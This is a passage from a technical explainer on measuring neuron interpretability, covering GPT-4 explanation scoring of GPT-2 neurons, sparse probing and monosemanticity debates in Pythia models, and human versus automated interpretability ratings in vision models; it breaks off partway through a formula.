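### Which excerpts to score on

One can test an explanation on random excerpts alone or on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. Bills and colleagues call the second method top-and-random scoring. The two methods can give very different results for the same explanation of the same neuron.

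Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on chess terms, which make up one token in 10,000, and 3 on a scattered 10% of other tokens. Its explanation is "chess terms", and the simulator applies it perfectly. If the test consists of five top excerpts with eight chess terms each and five random excerpts with none, the score is 0.94. On a very large random sample, the score is only 0.11, because nearly all of the neuron's activity is on tokens that the explanation doesn't cover.

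A small random sample may not give a meaningful score. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, and there is about a 97% chance that none of those tokens is a chess term. The simulator would then predict zero for every token, and constant predictions have no correlation with the neuron's real activations. In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give this rarity as a reason for including top excerpts. Another reason is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation. The top-and-random score at least shows whether the method could work on a unit that behaves simply when it is most active.

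A high top-and-random score means the explanation separates the neuron's strongest responses from ordinary text. A high random-only score means it also accounts for the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text, which is closer to what selectivity requires. The explanation in the chess example scores 0.94, but chess terms supply only about a third of one percent of the neuron's total activation, so it would be odd to call it a chess neuron.

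Neither kind of excerpt is a good test of whether an explanation is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to chess openings and GPT-4 describes it as a neuron for chess. The simulator will wrongly predict activity on other chess terms, but random text hardly ever contains any, so the mistake barely lowers the explanation's score. EleutherAI, a research group that later built its own scoring methods, makes the same criticism of random counterexamples. This weakness matters because Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad.

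The excerpts used for explaining and scoring also come from the same kind of text, so neither test would have exposed BERT's neuron 221. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that even high-scoring explanations could fail badly on other kinds of text.

### What the scores were

Most of the explanations scored low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data, reports an average score of about 0.15 over all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Even if all of these had scored 0.9, they would have added only 0.003 to the average, so most of it comes from neurons that scored below 0.8. In most layers, scores close to zero were the most common.

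OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the explanations did not capture the behaviour of the vast majority of neurons.

Scores also declined in deeper layers. Bills and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the current token alone by comparing GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary. The table can describe a neuron that responds to the word "king" wherever it occurs, but not one that responds to "king" only in a story about chess. Comparisons like this led them to some of their more interesting finds, including neurons that respond to similes, which no list of words can describe well.

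Foote and colleagues described neurons with graphs of the token sequences that activate them. The survey notes that these graphs, like GPT-4's explanations, became less accurate in later layers.

Bills and colleagues had contractors write explanations, which scored higher on average than GPT-4's but still scored low. This rules out the simplest reason for GPT-4's low average, that it missed explanations any careful reader would have seen.

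High-scoring explanations can also be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations for the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, whereas both would be 1 if the claims were true.

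A high correlation is compatible with a recall of 0.50. The correlation comes from excerpts, many of them chosen because the neuron is strongly active on them. Huang and colleagues instead started from the explanation and asked which text it covers. An explanation that is too broad covers a lot of text on which the neuron is inactive, and the top excerpts contain little of that text.

### Whether the explanations match what neurons do

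An explanation can predict when a neuron is active without telling us what the neuron contributes to the model. Bills and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the subject model's predictions changed. They compared this change with the change caused by fixing the neuron at its mean activation μ, which removes all the information it carries:

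ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(μ)

Here D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal next-token predictions and its predictions after the replacement. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. If D is 0.002 for the simulated activations and 0.008 for the mean activation, the ablation score is 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that changes the predictions as much as the mean does scores 0, and one that changes them more scores below 0.

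Ablation scoring takes much more compute than correlation scoring, because replacing activations requires a separate run of the subject model for each neuron, while a single run gives the activations of all its neurons. Bills and colleagues therefore used ablation mainly as a check, and found that correlation was a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the explanations that scored higher, because GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that worked well for another copy of GPT-4 but meant little to a human reader.

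The agreement between the two scores is limited evidence that an explanation captures a neuron's function. If the simulated activations are nearly the same as the real ones, putting them into the model will have nearly the same effect, whatever that effect is. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get a perfect score on both tests in either case.

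In a harder test, Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept, then intervened on the neuron to see whether the model's behaviour changed as that claim implies. They found little or no evidence that it did, even for the top-scoring explanations. One possible reason is that many neurons represent the concept together, so changing one has little effect. That would fit with superposition, but it would also make "the military neuron" a misleading name for any one of them.

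### Why scores fell in larger models

Atkinson and Feucht write that explanation scores "plummet" as the subject model grows, but they give no figures. OpenAI reports that the method works poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

Depth alone could lower the average score. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in the first layer of any model and 0.005 lower in each further layer. A model with 12 layers would then average 0.27 and one with 48 layers would average 0.18, even though the tenth layer would score the same in both. To test whether size matters apart from depth, one would have to compare layers at the same depth in models of different sizes.

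OpenAI's public data do not allow a clean comparison of this kind. OpenAI released explanations for both GPT-2 XL and the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, but it warns in the notes to its code, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In August 2023 it also reported a bug in how it had computed φ when it ran the models.

Even if depth accounts for the whole fall, there are at least four possible reasons why later layers score lower.

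The neurons themselves may be less selective. Bills and colleagues' search for better directions is some evidence that concepts in the model don't correspond to single neurons. They started from a random direction in a layer, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. After several rounds in layer 10, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Only about 1.5% of the neurons scored as high as the average direction. So the layer seems to contain explainable structure that single neurons don't isolate.

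However, the search optimises the same score that it reports, so the directions it finds would score somewhat higher than ordinary neurons in any network. The random directions in BERT also show that a direction can look meaningful without representing anything. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the 0.718 comes from the search alone.

OpenAI also found that training subject models with different activation functions (the φ in the MLP) raised the scores. The explaining method stayed the same, so the score must depend on something about the neurons. This doesn't show that model size has a similar effect. A different φ can also change how often neurons are active, which affects the correlation even if the neurons respond to the same concepts as before.

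Neurons in larger models may instead each respond to a single concept that is hard to put in a short phrase. OpenAI mentions that neurons could represent concepts that people don't have words for. The low scores of human explanations are consistent with this, but equally consistent with polysemantic neurons, since a short phrase wouldn't describe either kind of neuron well.

Neurons near the end of a model may also be easier to describe by what they promote than by what activates them. A neuron that promotes the word "York" after many different phrases would look incoherent to someone who reads only the text that activates it. For this reason, Bills and colleagues experimented with explanations based on the next token. *Circuit Insights* (2025), in its overview of later work, reports that descriptions improve when they cover both what activates a unit and what the unit promotes.

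The explainer and simulator are part of the problem. Average scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Larger simulators were more accurate, but none matched a human simulator. A weak simulator gives correct explanations low scores because it misjudges which tokens they apply to.

All of this shows that scores were too low, but not why they fell with model size. If GPT-4's mistakes took 0.1 off every score, they would lower the average equally for small and large models. To explain the fall, they would have to lower scores more in larger models. One could test this by having people explain random neurons from a small model and a large one. If the gap between the two models were much smaller with human explanations than with GPT-4's, GPT-4's explanations would be largely responsible for the fall. If the gap stayed the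 same, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the neurons themselves.

Finally, five excerpts may miss much of what a neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples to its explanations, ran the subject model on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanations using the resulting activations. This raised scores, so the original excerpts had left out useful information. Missing excerpts could also help explain why scores fall as models get larger, if larger models have more neurons for rare concepts or more meanings per neuron. For that explanation to hold, revision would have to raise scores more in larger models.

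The fall in scores shows that GPT-4 was worse at predicting a neuron's activations from a short explanation when the neuron came from a larger model. This is weak evidence that neurons become less selective as models grow.

### Fine-tuned explainers

Later work showed how much the method affects the score. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This chat model from Meta has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The researchers used the same basic procedure of explaining, simulating and scoring, but had the explainer write many descriptions per neuron and kept the best.

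Their neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, so each needed two descriptions. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on American West Coast places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast". A description of only its positive activations would omit its response to West Coast places.

Choi and colleagues began with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For each of 2,000 random neurons, it wrote 50 descriptions of each side, using 10 to 20 top-activating excerpts. A simulator scored the descriptions on the top 20 excerpts from a separate part of the corpus plus five random ones. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 descriptions for each side of every neuron in the model, and the team again kept the best.

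A prompted simulator would have been too slow, so they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

One neuron in the last layer responds to word fragments that contain "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". The explainer wrote five descriptions of it. The one that identified these fragments scored 0.86, while the others, which mentioned such things as technical terms and official documentation, scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.28. With only one attempt, this neuron would most likely have received a very low score, and a researcher might have counted it as unselective. Across neurons, the average best score rose with the number of attempts along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

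Choi and colleagues compared their explainer's descriptions of 100 random neurons with those written by one of the researchers, who had outscored three other experts in a trial and could revise each description after seeing the simulator's score. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description was better for 75 of the 100 neurons.

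The comparison is slightly uneven because the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the person made about three. Testing on new excerpts removes most of the luck in choosing the best description, but more attempts still make a good description more likely. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer, so it might have worked better with that style. To check this, the researchers scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that they had prompted but not fine-tuned. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but by less, at 0.38 against 0.34.

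The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 matters more for measuring selectivity than the comparison with the person does. Only the simulator changed, while the neurons, descriptions and excerpts stayed the same. The difference of 0.23 is larger than the average score in GPT-2 XL, which is 0.15. So if two studies use different simulators, a gap this large between their scores may not reflect any difference between the neurons.

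Scores also varied differently with depth. In Llama, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of 32 and then rose again, and the pattern was similar with three different explainers. This is evidence against a general rule that later layers are harder to explain. In most layers, the most common scores were close to or above 0.5, whereas those of Bills and colleagues were close to zero. The two studies used different models, corpora, explainers and simulators, so the higher scores don't show that Llama's neurons are more selective than GPT-2's, but low scores are evidently not inevitable in large models.

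Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mostly reflect top-activating excerpts. When they used the descriptions to investigate the chat model's errors, the neurons involved sometimes had activations well below those on the top excerpts. They also found neurons with biblical descriptions that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and they suggest superposition as a possible cause. A description may therefore fit a neuron's top excerpts but be a poor guide to what the neuron is doing in a particular conversation.

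### What researchers use now

Some researchers still use the simulation score. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) applied it with GPT-4o mini to every neuron of one experimental model, but left out the others because of limits on time and money. Many researchers have moved to a simpler test, in which an AI model reads the explanation and decides which of several new excerpts activate the neuron, instead of predicting a number for every token.

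*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this test to a model that keeps only the most active neurons on each token. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description and then predicted which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, as half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. These scores are accuracies rather than correlations, so guessing would give 0.5. The gap suggests that, at a fixed width, the way a model limits its active neurons can greatly affect the score, as the activation function did in OpenAI's experiments.

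*NeuronScope* allows several explanations per neuron, so a single phrase no longer has to cover everything the neuron responds to. This removes one source of low scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) re-analyses Bills and colleagues' data to see how much of a simulation score depends on the explanation.

In a larger change, many researchers stopped explaining neurons and turned to the units of sparse autoencoders, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found easier to interpret. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations about as sparsely as these units do, and that about 100 neurons were enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They chose neurons by their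 effect on the model's output, whether or not anyone could explain them in a phrase.

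## Searching for neurons that respond to a chosen concept

GPT-4 had to work out from a few excerpts what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responded to. Researchers can instead choose a concept, such as French text, and search a model for neurons that respond to it. They then don't have to describe any neuron in words, and they can use the same concepts for models of every size. Two research groups did this with the same family of models and some of the same labelled texts, but reached opposite conclusions. One found that, on average, concepts became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while the other concluded that larger models are less monosemantic.

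### Probes limited to a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present in the text. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so a good result shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore trained k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons. Such a probe predicts that the concept is present if

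w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_k m_k + c > 0,

where the m's are the activations of the chosen neurons and the w's and c are learned numbers. With k = 1, the probe is just a threshold on a single neuron. If that is enough to separate French from other text, the neuron may be dedicated to French.

Trying every combination of neurons would take too long, since even pairs number 134 million in a layer of 16,384 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues first ranked each layer's neurons by the difference between their mean activations with and without the concept, and kept the top 1,024. For single neurons, this simple ranking worked as well as far slower methods.

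They scored each probe on held-out examples, which removes most of the luck of searching. Their measure was F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall R (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect probe has an F1 of 1, but a useless probe's F1 depends on how common the concept is in the test. A probe that always answers "yes" gets 0.20 if one text in nine has the concept and 0.67 if half do. Averaged over all models and concepts, the best single neurons scored about 0.83, while random neurons scored 0.57. An F1 of 0.6 therefore doesn't necessarily show that a neuron responds to the concept.

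The seven models came from the Pythia family and ranged from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 neurons). All were trained on the same text in the same order, which removes one of the main problems in comparing models of different sizes. The more than 100 concepts included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, capital letters, 21 compound words such as "social security", parts of scientific papers, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

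### How concepts changed with model size

Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represented concepts more sparsely on average, so fewer neurons were enough to recognise a concept, but the effect varied widely between concepts. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

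Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that could produce this mixture. The first is that models learn concepts roughly in order of usefulness, and larger models learn more of them. Even a small model would then learn parts of speech, while a dedicated neuron for a rarer fact would appear only above a certain size.

The second process, neuron splitting, works in the opposite direction. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. Suppose the small model's neuron identifies capitals perfectly, and three neurons in the large model each respond to a different third of the capitalized text. Each of the three has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/3, so the best single-neuron F1 falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the new neurons are, if anything, more selective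 than the old one.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign of splitting, but they did not trace one neuron's function across models. They propose a direct test, trying to predict a coarse neuron's activations from the sum of a few finer ones. Until somebody does this for many concepts, it will be hard to say how often a falling score means that a concept has split rather than spread over unrelated neurons.

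### High scores on a narrow test

A high F1 means that a concept is easy to read from a neuron, but the neuron may also respond to many things the test leaves out. To test for the compound word "social security", Gurnee and colleagues compared passages ending in that phrase with passages ending in "social" or "security" combined with a different word. Many neurons separated the two sets almost perfectly, but on ordinary text the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

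One of these neurons, in the smallest model, responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" (the start of "International Covenant") and many other phrases. A sample of 300 million tokens showed much of this variety. But in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a judge who saw only those 20 might well call it monosemantic.

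The model can still detect "social security" by combining neurons that each respond to other things too. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all respond to the phrase but otherwise respond to mostly different things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers checked. This is an example of superposition in a real language model, and it shows why a concept can be easy to find even when none of the neurons involved is selective for it.

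Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are more meaningful than random directions. In BERT's embedding, random directions looked as meaningful as single coordinates. But in the early MLP layers of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best 50 neurons identified compound words better than the best 50 random combinations of neurons. This gives some reason to study single neurons in those layers, even polysemantic ones.

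The evidence for a French neuron is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues recorded its activation on every token, not just its average over a passage, which let them rule out a narrower response, such as one to French nouns alone. The neuron was active on French and mostly inactive on the other languages, although it also responded to French names in other text. They call such neurons apparently monosemantic but stress that this is hard to prove, because it would require searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions and having correct labels. A neuron that seemed to identify the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but in ordinary text less than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

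### The claim that monosemanticity falls with size

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They compare a small network to a pupil who memorises answers, and a large one to an adult who can combine skills to solve new problems. To measure monosemanticity during training without labelled concepts, they defined a score for a neuron's activation z on each input:

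φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the neuron's mean activation on earlier inputs and S² is its variance. If a neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 7 scores (7 − 1)²/2² = 9. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active, so its rare activations score highly.

The score measures how unusual an activation is. It doesn't show whether the inputs that cause unusual activations have anything in common. Its average over all the inputs used to calculate the mean and variance is about 1 for every neuron, because the variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. To compare neurons, one has to compare each neuron's scores on different groups of inputs.

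Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, searched for neurons that respond to chosen concepts in six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three sets of texts from Gurnee and colleagues, labelled with nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources. In each model they picked 1,000 neurons at random, and for each neuron they found the label with the highest average score.

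They then compared the scores on that label's texts with the scores on all texts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_label(x) − F_all(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. D fell as the models grew, in all three sets of texts, except that the smallest model gave abnormal results on code. The average score on the best label fell too.

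Wang and colleagues had checked that neurons picked by sparse probing score much higher on their own concept than on other text, so the score does respond to real French neurons. But other kinds of neuron can get surprising results. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 texts in each of nine languages, and each neuron is either fully active on a text or completely inactive:

| Texts that activate the neuron | Average score on French | D for French |
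|---|---|---|
| All French texts | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| All French and Spanish texts | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| Ten French texts about fishing | 9.0 | 0.01 |
| Ten texts about fishing in each language | 1.0 | 0 |

The neuron for two languages has nearly as high a D as the one for French alone. The neuron for fishing in any language is perfectly selective, but it gets the same results as a neuron that fluctuates at random, because fishing isn't one of the labels.

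If larger models use more of their neurons for narrow topics that occur in several languages, both the average score and D will fall even if the neurons become more selective. The experiment is good evidence that a typical neuron in a larger Pythia model is less aligned with these 27 labels, but much weaker evidence that the neuron is less monosemantic.

### Disabling a French neuron

Both groups also measured the effect of disabling a model's French neuron. Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at zero and measured the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token less well. Disabling one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

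Wang and colleagues repeated the test on three sizes of Pythia and found the same pattern, which they took as a hint that monosemanticity falls with size. However, they report that the damage from disabling the French neuron was mostly confined to French in all three models. If the neuron had become less selective, disabling it should have done more harm to other languages relative to French. The pattern shows that the neuron's importance fell, and Morcos and colleagues found that importance and selectivity are different properties when they removed units from image classifiers.

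The larger model may simply have more French neurons. If ten neurons carry much the same information, the model can lose any one of them and rely on the other nine. Having more neurons should therefore cause some decline in the effect of removing one. That effect fell by a factor of 40 between the smallest and the largest model, while the number of neurons rose by a factor of 43. The similarity may be a coincidence, because effects of this kind don't simply add up, but it shows that the fall can be explained with few assumptions about selectivity.

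A fairer test would disable the same share of each model's neurons, for example the best French neuron in the small model and the best 43 in the large one. If performance on French then fell by about as much in both models, redundancy would be the likely explanation. Finding all 43 takes care because a sparse probe tends to leave out neurons that duplicate those it already includes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons found so far and searching again.

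Disabling neurons that responded to facts about people, such as a person's occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers suggest that other neurons may have compensated, or that the model had already worked out the fact in an earlier layer and the disabled neurons were only responding to it. The same could be true of neurons that respond to French in a model with 32 layers. A probe can't distinguish a neuron that the model needs from one that only responds to the concept.

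### The best neuron and the typical neuron

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best neurons for each concept, while Wang and colleagues sampled neurons at random. This difference is more important than the choice of concepts or model family, which can't explain the disagreement because the two groups used some of the same concepts and the same family of models.

Suppose a small model with 12,288 neurons has 100 that are selective for a language, and a large one with 524,288 neurons has 1,000. A search is more likely to find an excellent neuron for each language in the large model, because it has ten times as many selective neurons. But their share falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, so a random sample of 1,000 neurons from each model would contain about eight selective neurons for the small model and two for the large one. A study that searched for the best neurons would correctly report that language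 neurons improved with size, while a study that sampled at random would correctly report that they became rarer.

Even if the mix of neurons stays the same, the best of 524,288 neurons will usually fit a concept better than the best of 12,288, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. This improvement is real and holds up on new text, but it doesn't show whether neurons in general have become more selective.

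The two results are therefore compatible. The rise in sparsity could mean that larger models have better dedicated neurons for some of the listed concepts, and the fall in D could mean that a smaller share of neurons follow those concepts. Finding out which change dominates would require running both measurements on the same models and counting the neurons above a fixed score, both in total and as a share of all neurons.

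### Whether monosemanticity goes with better performance

Yan, Xiang and colleagues dispute the link between monosemanticity and model size in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024). They used a measure that needs no text, the length of a neuron's input weight vector multiplied by its bias (the learned offset added before φ). Gurnee and colleagues introduced this measure and used it to argue that early layers have more superposition.

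The measure relies on the fact that concepts interfere when they are crowded into too few dimensions, and a negative bias can filter out the interference. In an idealised example with concepts that never occur together, storing five of them in two dimensions takes weights of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, while storing ten takes weights of length 2.3 and a bias of −4.2. A strongly negative product of weight length and bias therefore suggests crowding, although Gurnee and colleagues caution that other things could cause the same pattern in the weights.

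By this measure, Yan and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model looked more monosemantic than its 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model looked less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models looked more monosemantic than a medium-sized one, but the still larger GPT-Neo looked less monosemantic than all three. They add that comparisons between models may be unreliable because training data and methods differ. That objection is weaker for the Pythia models, which had the same training data, though their shapes vary (the 1-billion model has 16 layers and the 410-million one has 24).

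Yan and colleagues did find a positive relationship between monosemanticity and capacity within single models, where "capacity" means how well a model learns people's preferences. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to be more likely to give the answers people prefer. In three GPT-2 models, this increased monosemanticity in the earlier layers, though it declined in later ones. The result doesn't show that larger models are more monosemantic.

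The weight measure doesn't work for Llama models, because they have no biases. The measure used for them was decorrelation, which is 1 minus the cosine between a layer's activations on different inputs. DPO increased decorrelation too, and adding a term to the training objective to encourage it improved the results further.

But decorrelation can't show whether single neurons are selective. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) on a French text and (0, 1) on a German one. Each neuron responds to one language, and the cosine between the texts is 0. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The cosine is still 0, but the second neuron now responds equally to both languages. In Llama, the difference between the layer's responses to different texts increased, which may or may not have made its neurons more selective.

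Wang and colleagues improved performance by doing the opposite, suppressing the neurons with the highest scores. BERT's average score on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. Two simpler ways of disabling the same neurons, which they argue don't reduce monosemanticity and may increase it, reached 79.6 and 79.8. But in a medium-sized image classifier, both simpler methods did exactly as well as the main one.

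When they later suppressed 2% of neurons in the middle layers of Pythia models during training, accuracy on three question sets, tested without worked examples, rose by about 2% on average. Randomly switching off a fifth of the units worked equally well in the 410-million-parameter model but worse in the other two. Each model received only a tenth of Pythia's usual training. These experiments suggest that discouraging extreme activations can help a little, but they don't show that larger models perform better because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They also don't contradict Yan and colleagues much, because the two groups measured different things.

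### Neurons for concepts that nobody listed

A search for a fixed list of concepts can only find neurons that respond to those concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tested fewer than 200 concepts. Even if each one had 100 dedicated neurons in the largest Pythia model, that would be fewer than 20,000 of its 524,288 neurons, or under 4%. The rest could be polysemantic, or perfectly selective for concepts that were not on the list.

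A neuron can also respond to a concept that is close to a listed one but not identical to it. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to verbs, they found one that was active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Another was active on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and a researcher who saw only their mediocre F1 scores might conclude that the neurons were polysemantic.

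A search can also fail to find a neuron because of its labels. On the programming-language texts, Wang and colleagues found 37 neurons with an F1 above 0.9, 21 of them related to Python and none to HTML or XML. The models may have no good neurons for those two formats, or the labels may be too coarse to reveal them. Files labelled HTML or XML often contain a lot of ordinary prose, so even a perfect HTML neuron could score poorly when its activations are averaged over a whole file.

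A fixed list of concepts also becomes less suitable as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues warn that larger models may use more specific concepts, which texts labelled for a small model may not cover. If the list includes "capital letters" but not "abbreviations", a search would find the small model's neuron for capital letters but miss the more specific neurons that replaced it in the larger model.

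## Vision models rated by people and by machine

Researchers don't need a list of concepts if they ask whether people can predict what activates a unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine vision models this way and found no sign that larger models or larger datasets make units easier to understand. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the people with an automatic score and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. This covers nearly every unit in those models but uses only a few hundred images per unit.

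### The two-image task

The task comes from earlier work by Borowski and colleagues on a single image classifier, GoogLeNet. A person sees nine images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it least. The person also sees two new images, one from each end of the range, and picks the one that better fits the strongly activating set. If those nine images all show stripes and one of the new ones shows a zebra, the choice is easy. The person doesn't have to name the concept or know that a network is involved. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

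The images came from the training set of ImageNet, which contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the 200 images that activated it most, the top 1 in 6,400. They used the top 180 as references, spread over 20 trials so that each trial covered a similar range of activations, and the next 20 as the new images. The weakly activating images came from the 200 that activated the unit least. In a separate condition, people saw synthetic reference images, which a program had made by adjusting random noise until it activated the unit strongly.

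In most of the models, a unit was a channel, with its activation averaged over the whole image. The researchers picked 84 units per model by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. The scores therefore describe an average layer rather than an average unit. A unit in a layer of 64 channels was 32 times as likely to be sampled as one in a layer of 2,048.

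More than 1,900 workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and speed. Thirty people judged each unit.

### Nine models with similar scores

There were two reasons to expect scale to help. Larger models can give more concepts their own unit, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same visual features. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images from the web.

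With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and few of the differences between models were statistically significant. The smallest and oldest model, GoogLeNet, had the highest score. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. Synthetic reference images helped people less than natural ones in every model tested with both, and the more accurate classifiers tended to score lower with synthetic images.

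The range of sizes is narrow by current standards. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, whereas the largest Pythia model in the language studies has about 100 times as many as the smallest. In 2023, the largest vision model already had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its weights weren't public. The nine models also differ in design, so a benefit from size could have offset a harm from the newer designs.

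### How small an effect the study could detect

Before the main experiment, the researchers and some colleagues did the task themselves on two models, whose scores differed by 10 percentage points. They decided that a difference of this size would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed 86 units per model for a 95% chance of detecting it at a 1% significance level. They used 84 so that the trials divided evenly among participants.

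Smaller differences would usually have escaped them. In the pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about

15 × √(2/84) = 2.3 points.

At the 1% level, such an experiment detects a real 5-point difference about one time in three and a 3-point difference about one time in ten. The published analysis also corrected for comparing every pair of models, which makes small differences even harder to detect. The study is good evidence against a 10-point gain over this range of sizes, but it provides little evidence about a 3-point gain.

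GoogLeNet's first place doesn't necessarily make a small benefit from scale unlikely, because its units were sampled differently. To match earlier work, they came only from the last layers of its main blocks, while the samples from the other convolutional models also included normalization layers. A fair comparison would need ratings for all the units in each model, which would be too expensive with human raters. The researchers estimated that rating GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units alone would cost about $25,000.

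### Replacing the people with a formula

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed moving such experiments from people to computers. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel, 2024) presented the new score at a workshop that March, and a retitled version appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

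The Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look, to solve the same task. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers using several vision models fine-tuned to match people's judgements, then takes the cosine between the two lists.

Call the strongly activating references E⁺ and the weakly activating ones E⁻, and the two new images q⁺ and q⁻. For any new image q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the nine images in E. The formula first asks how much more each new image resembles the strong set than the weak one:

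Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

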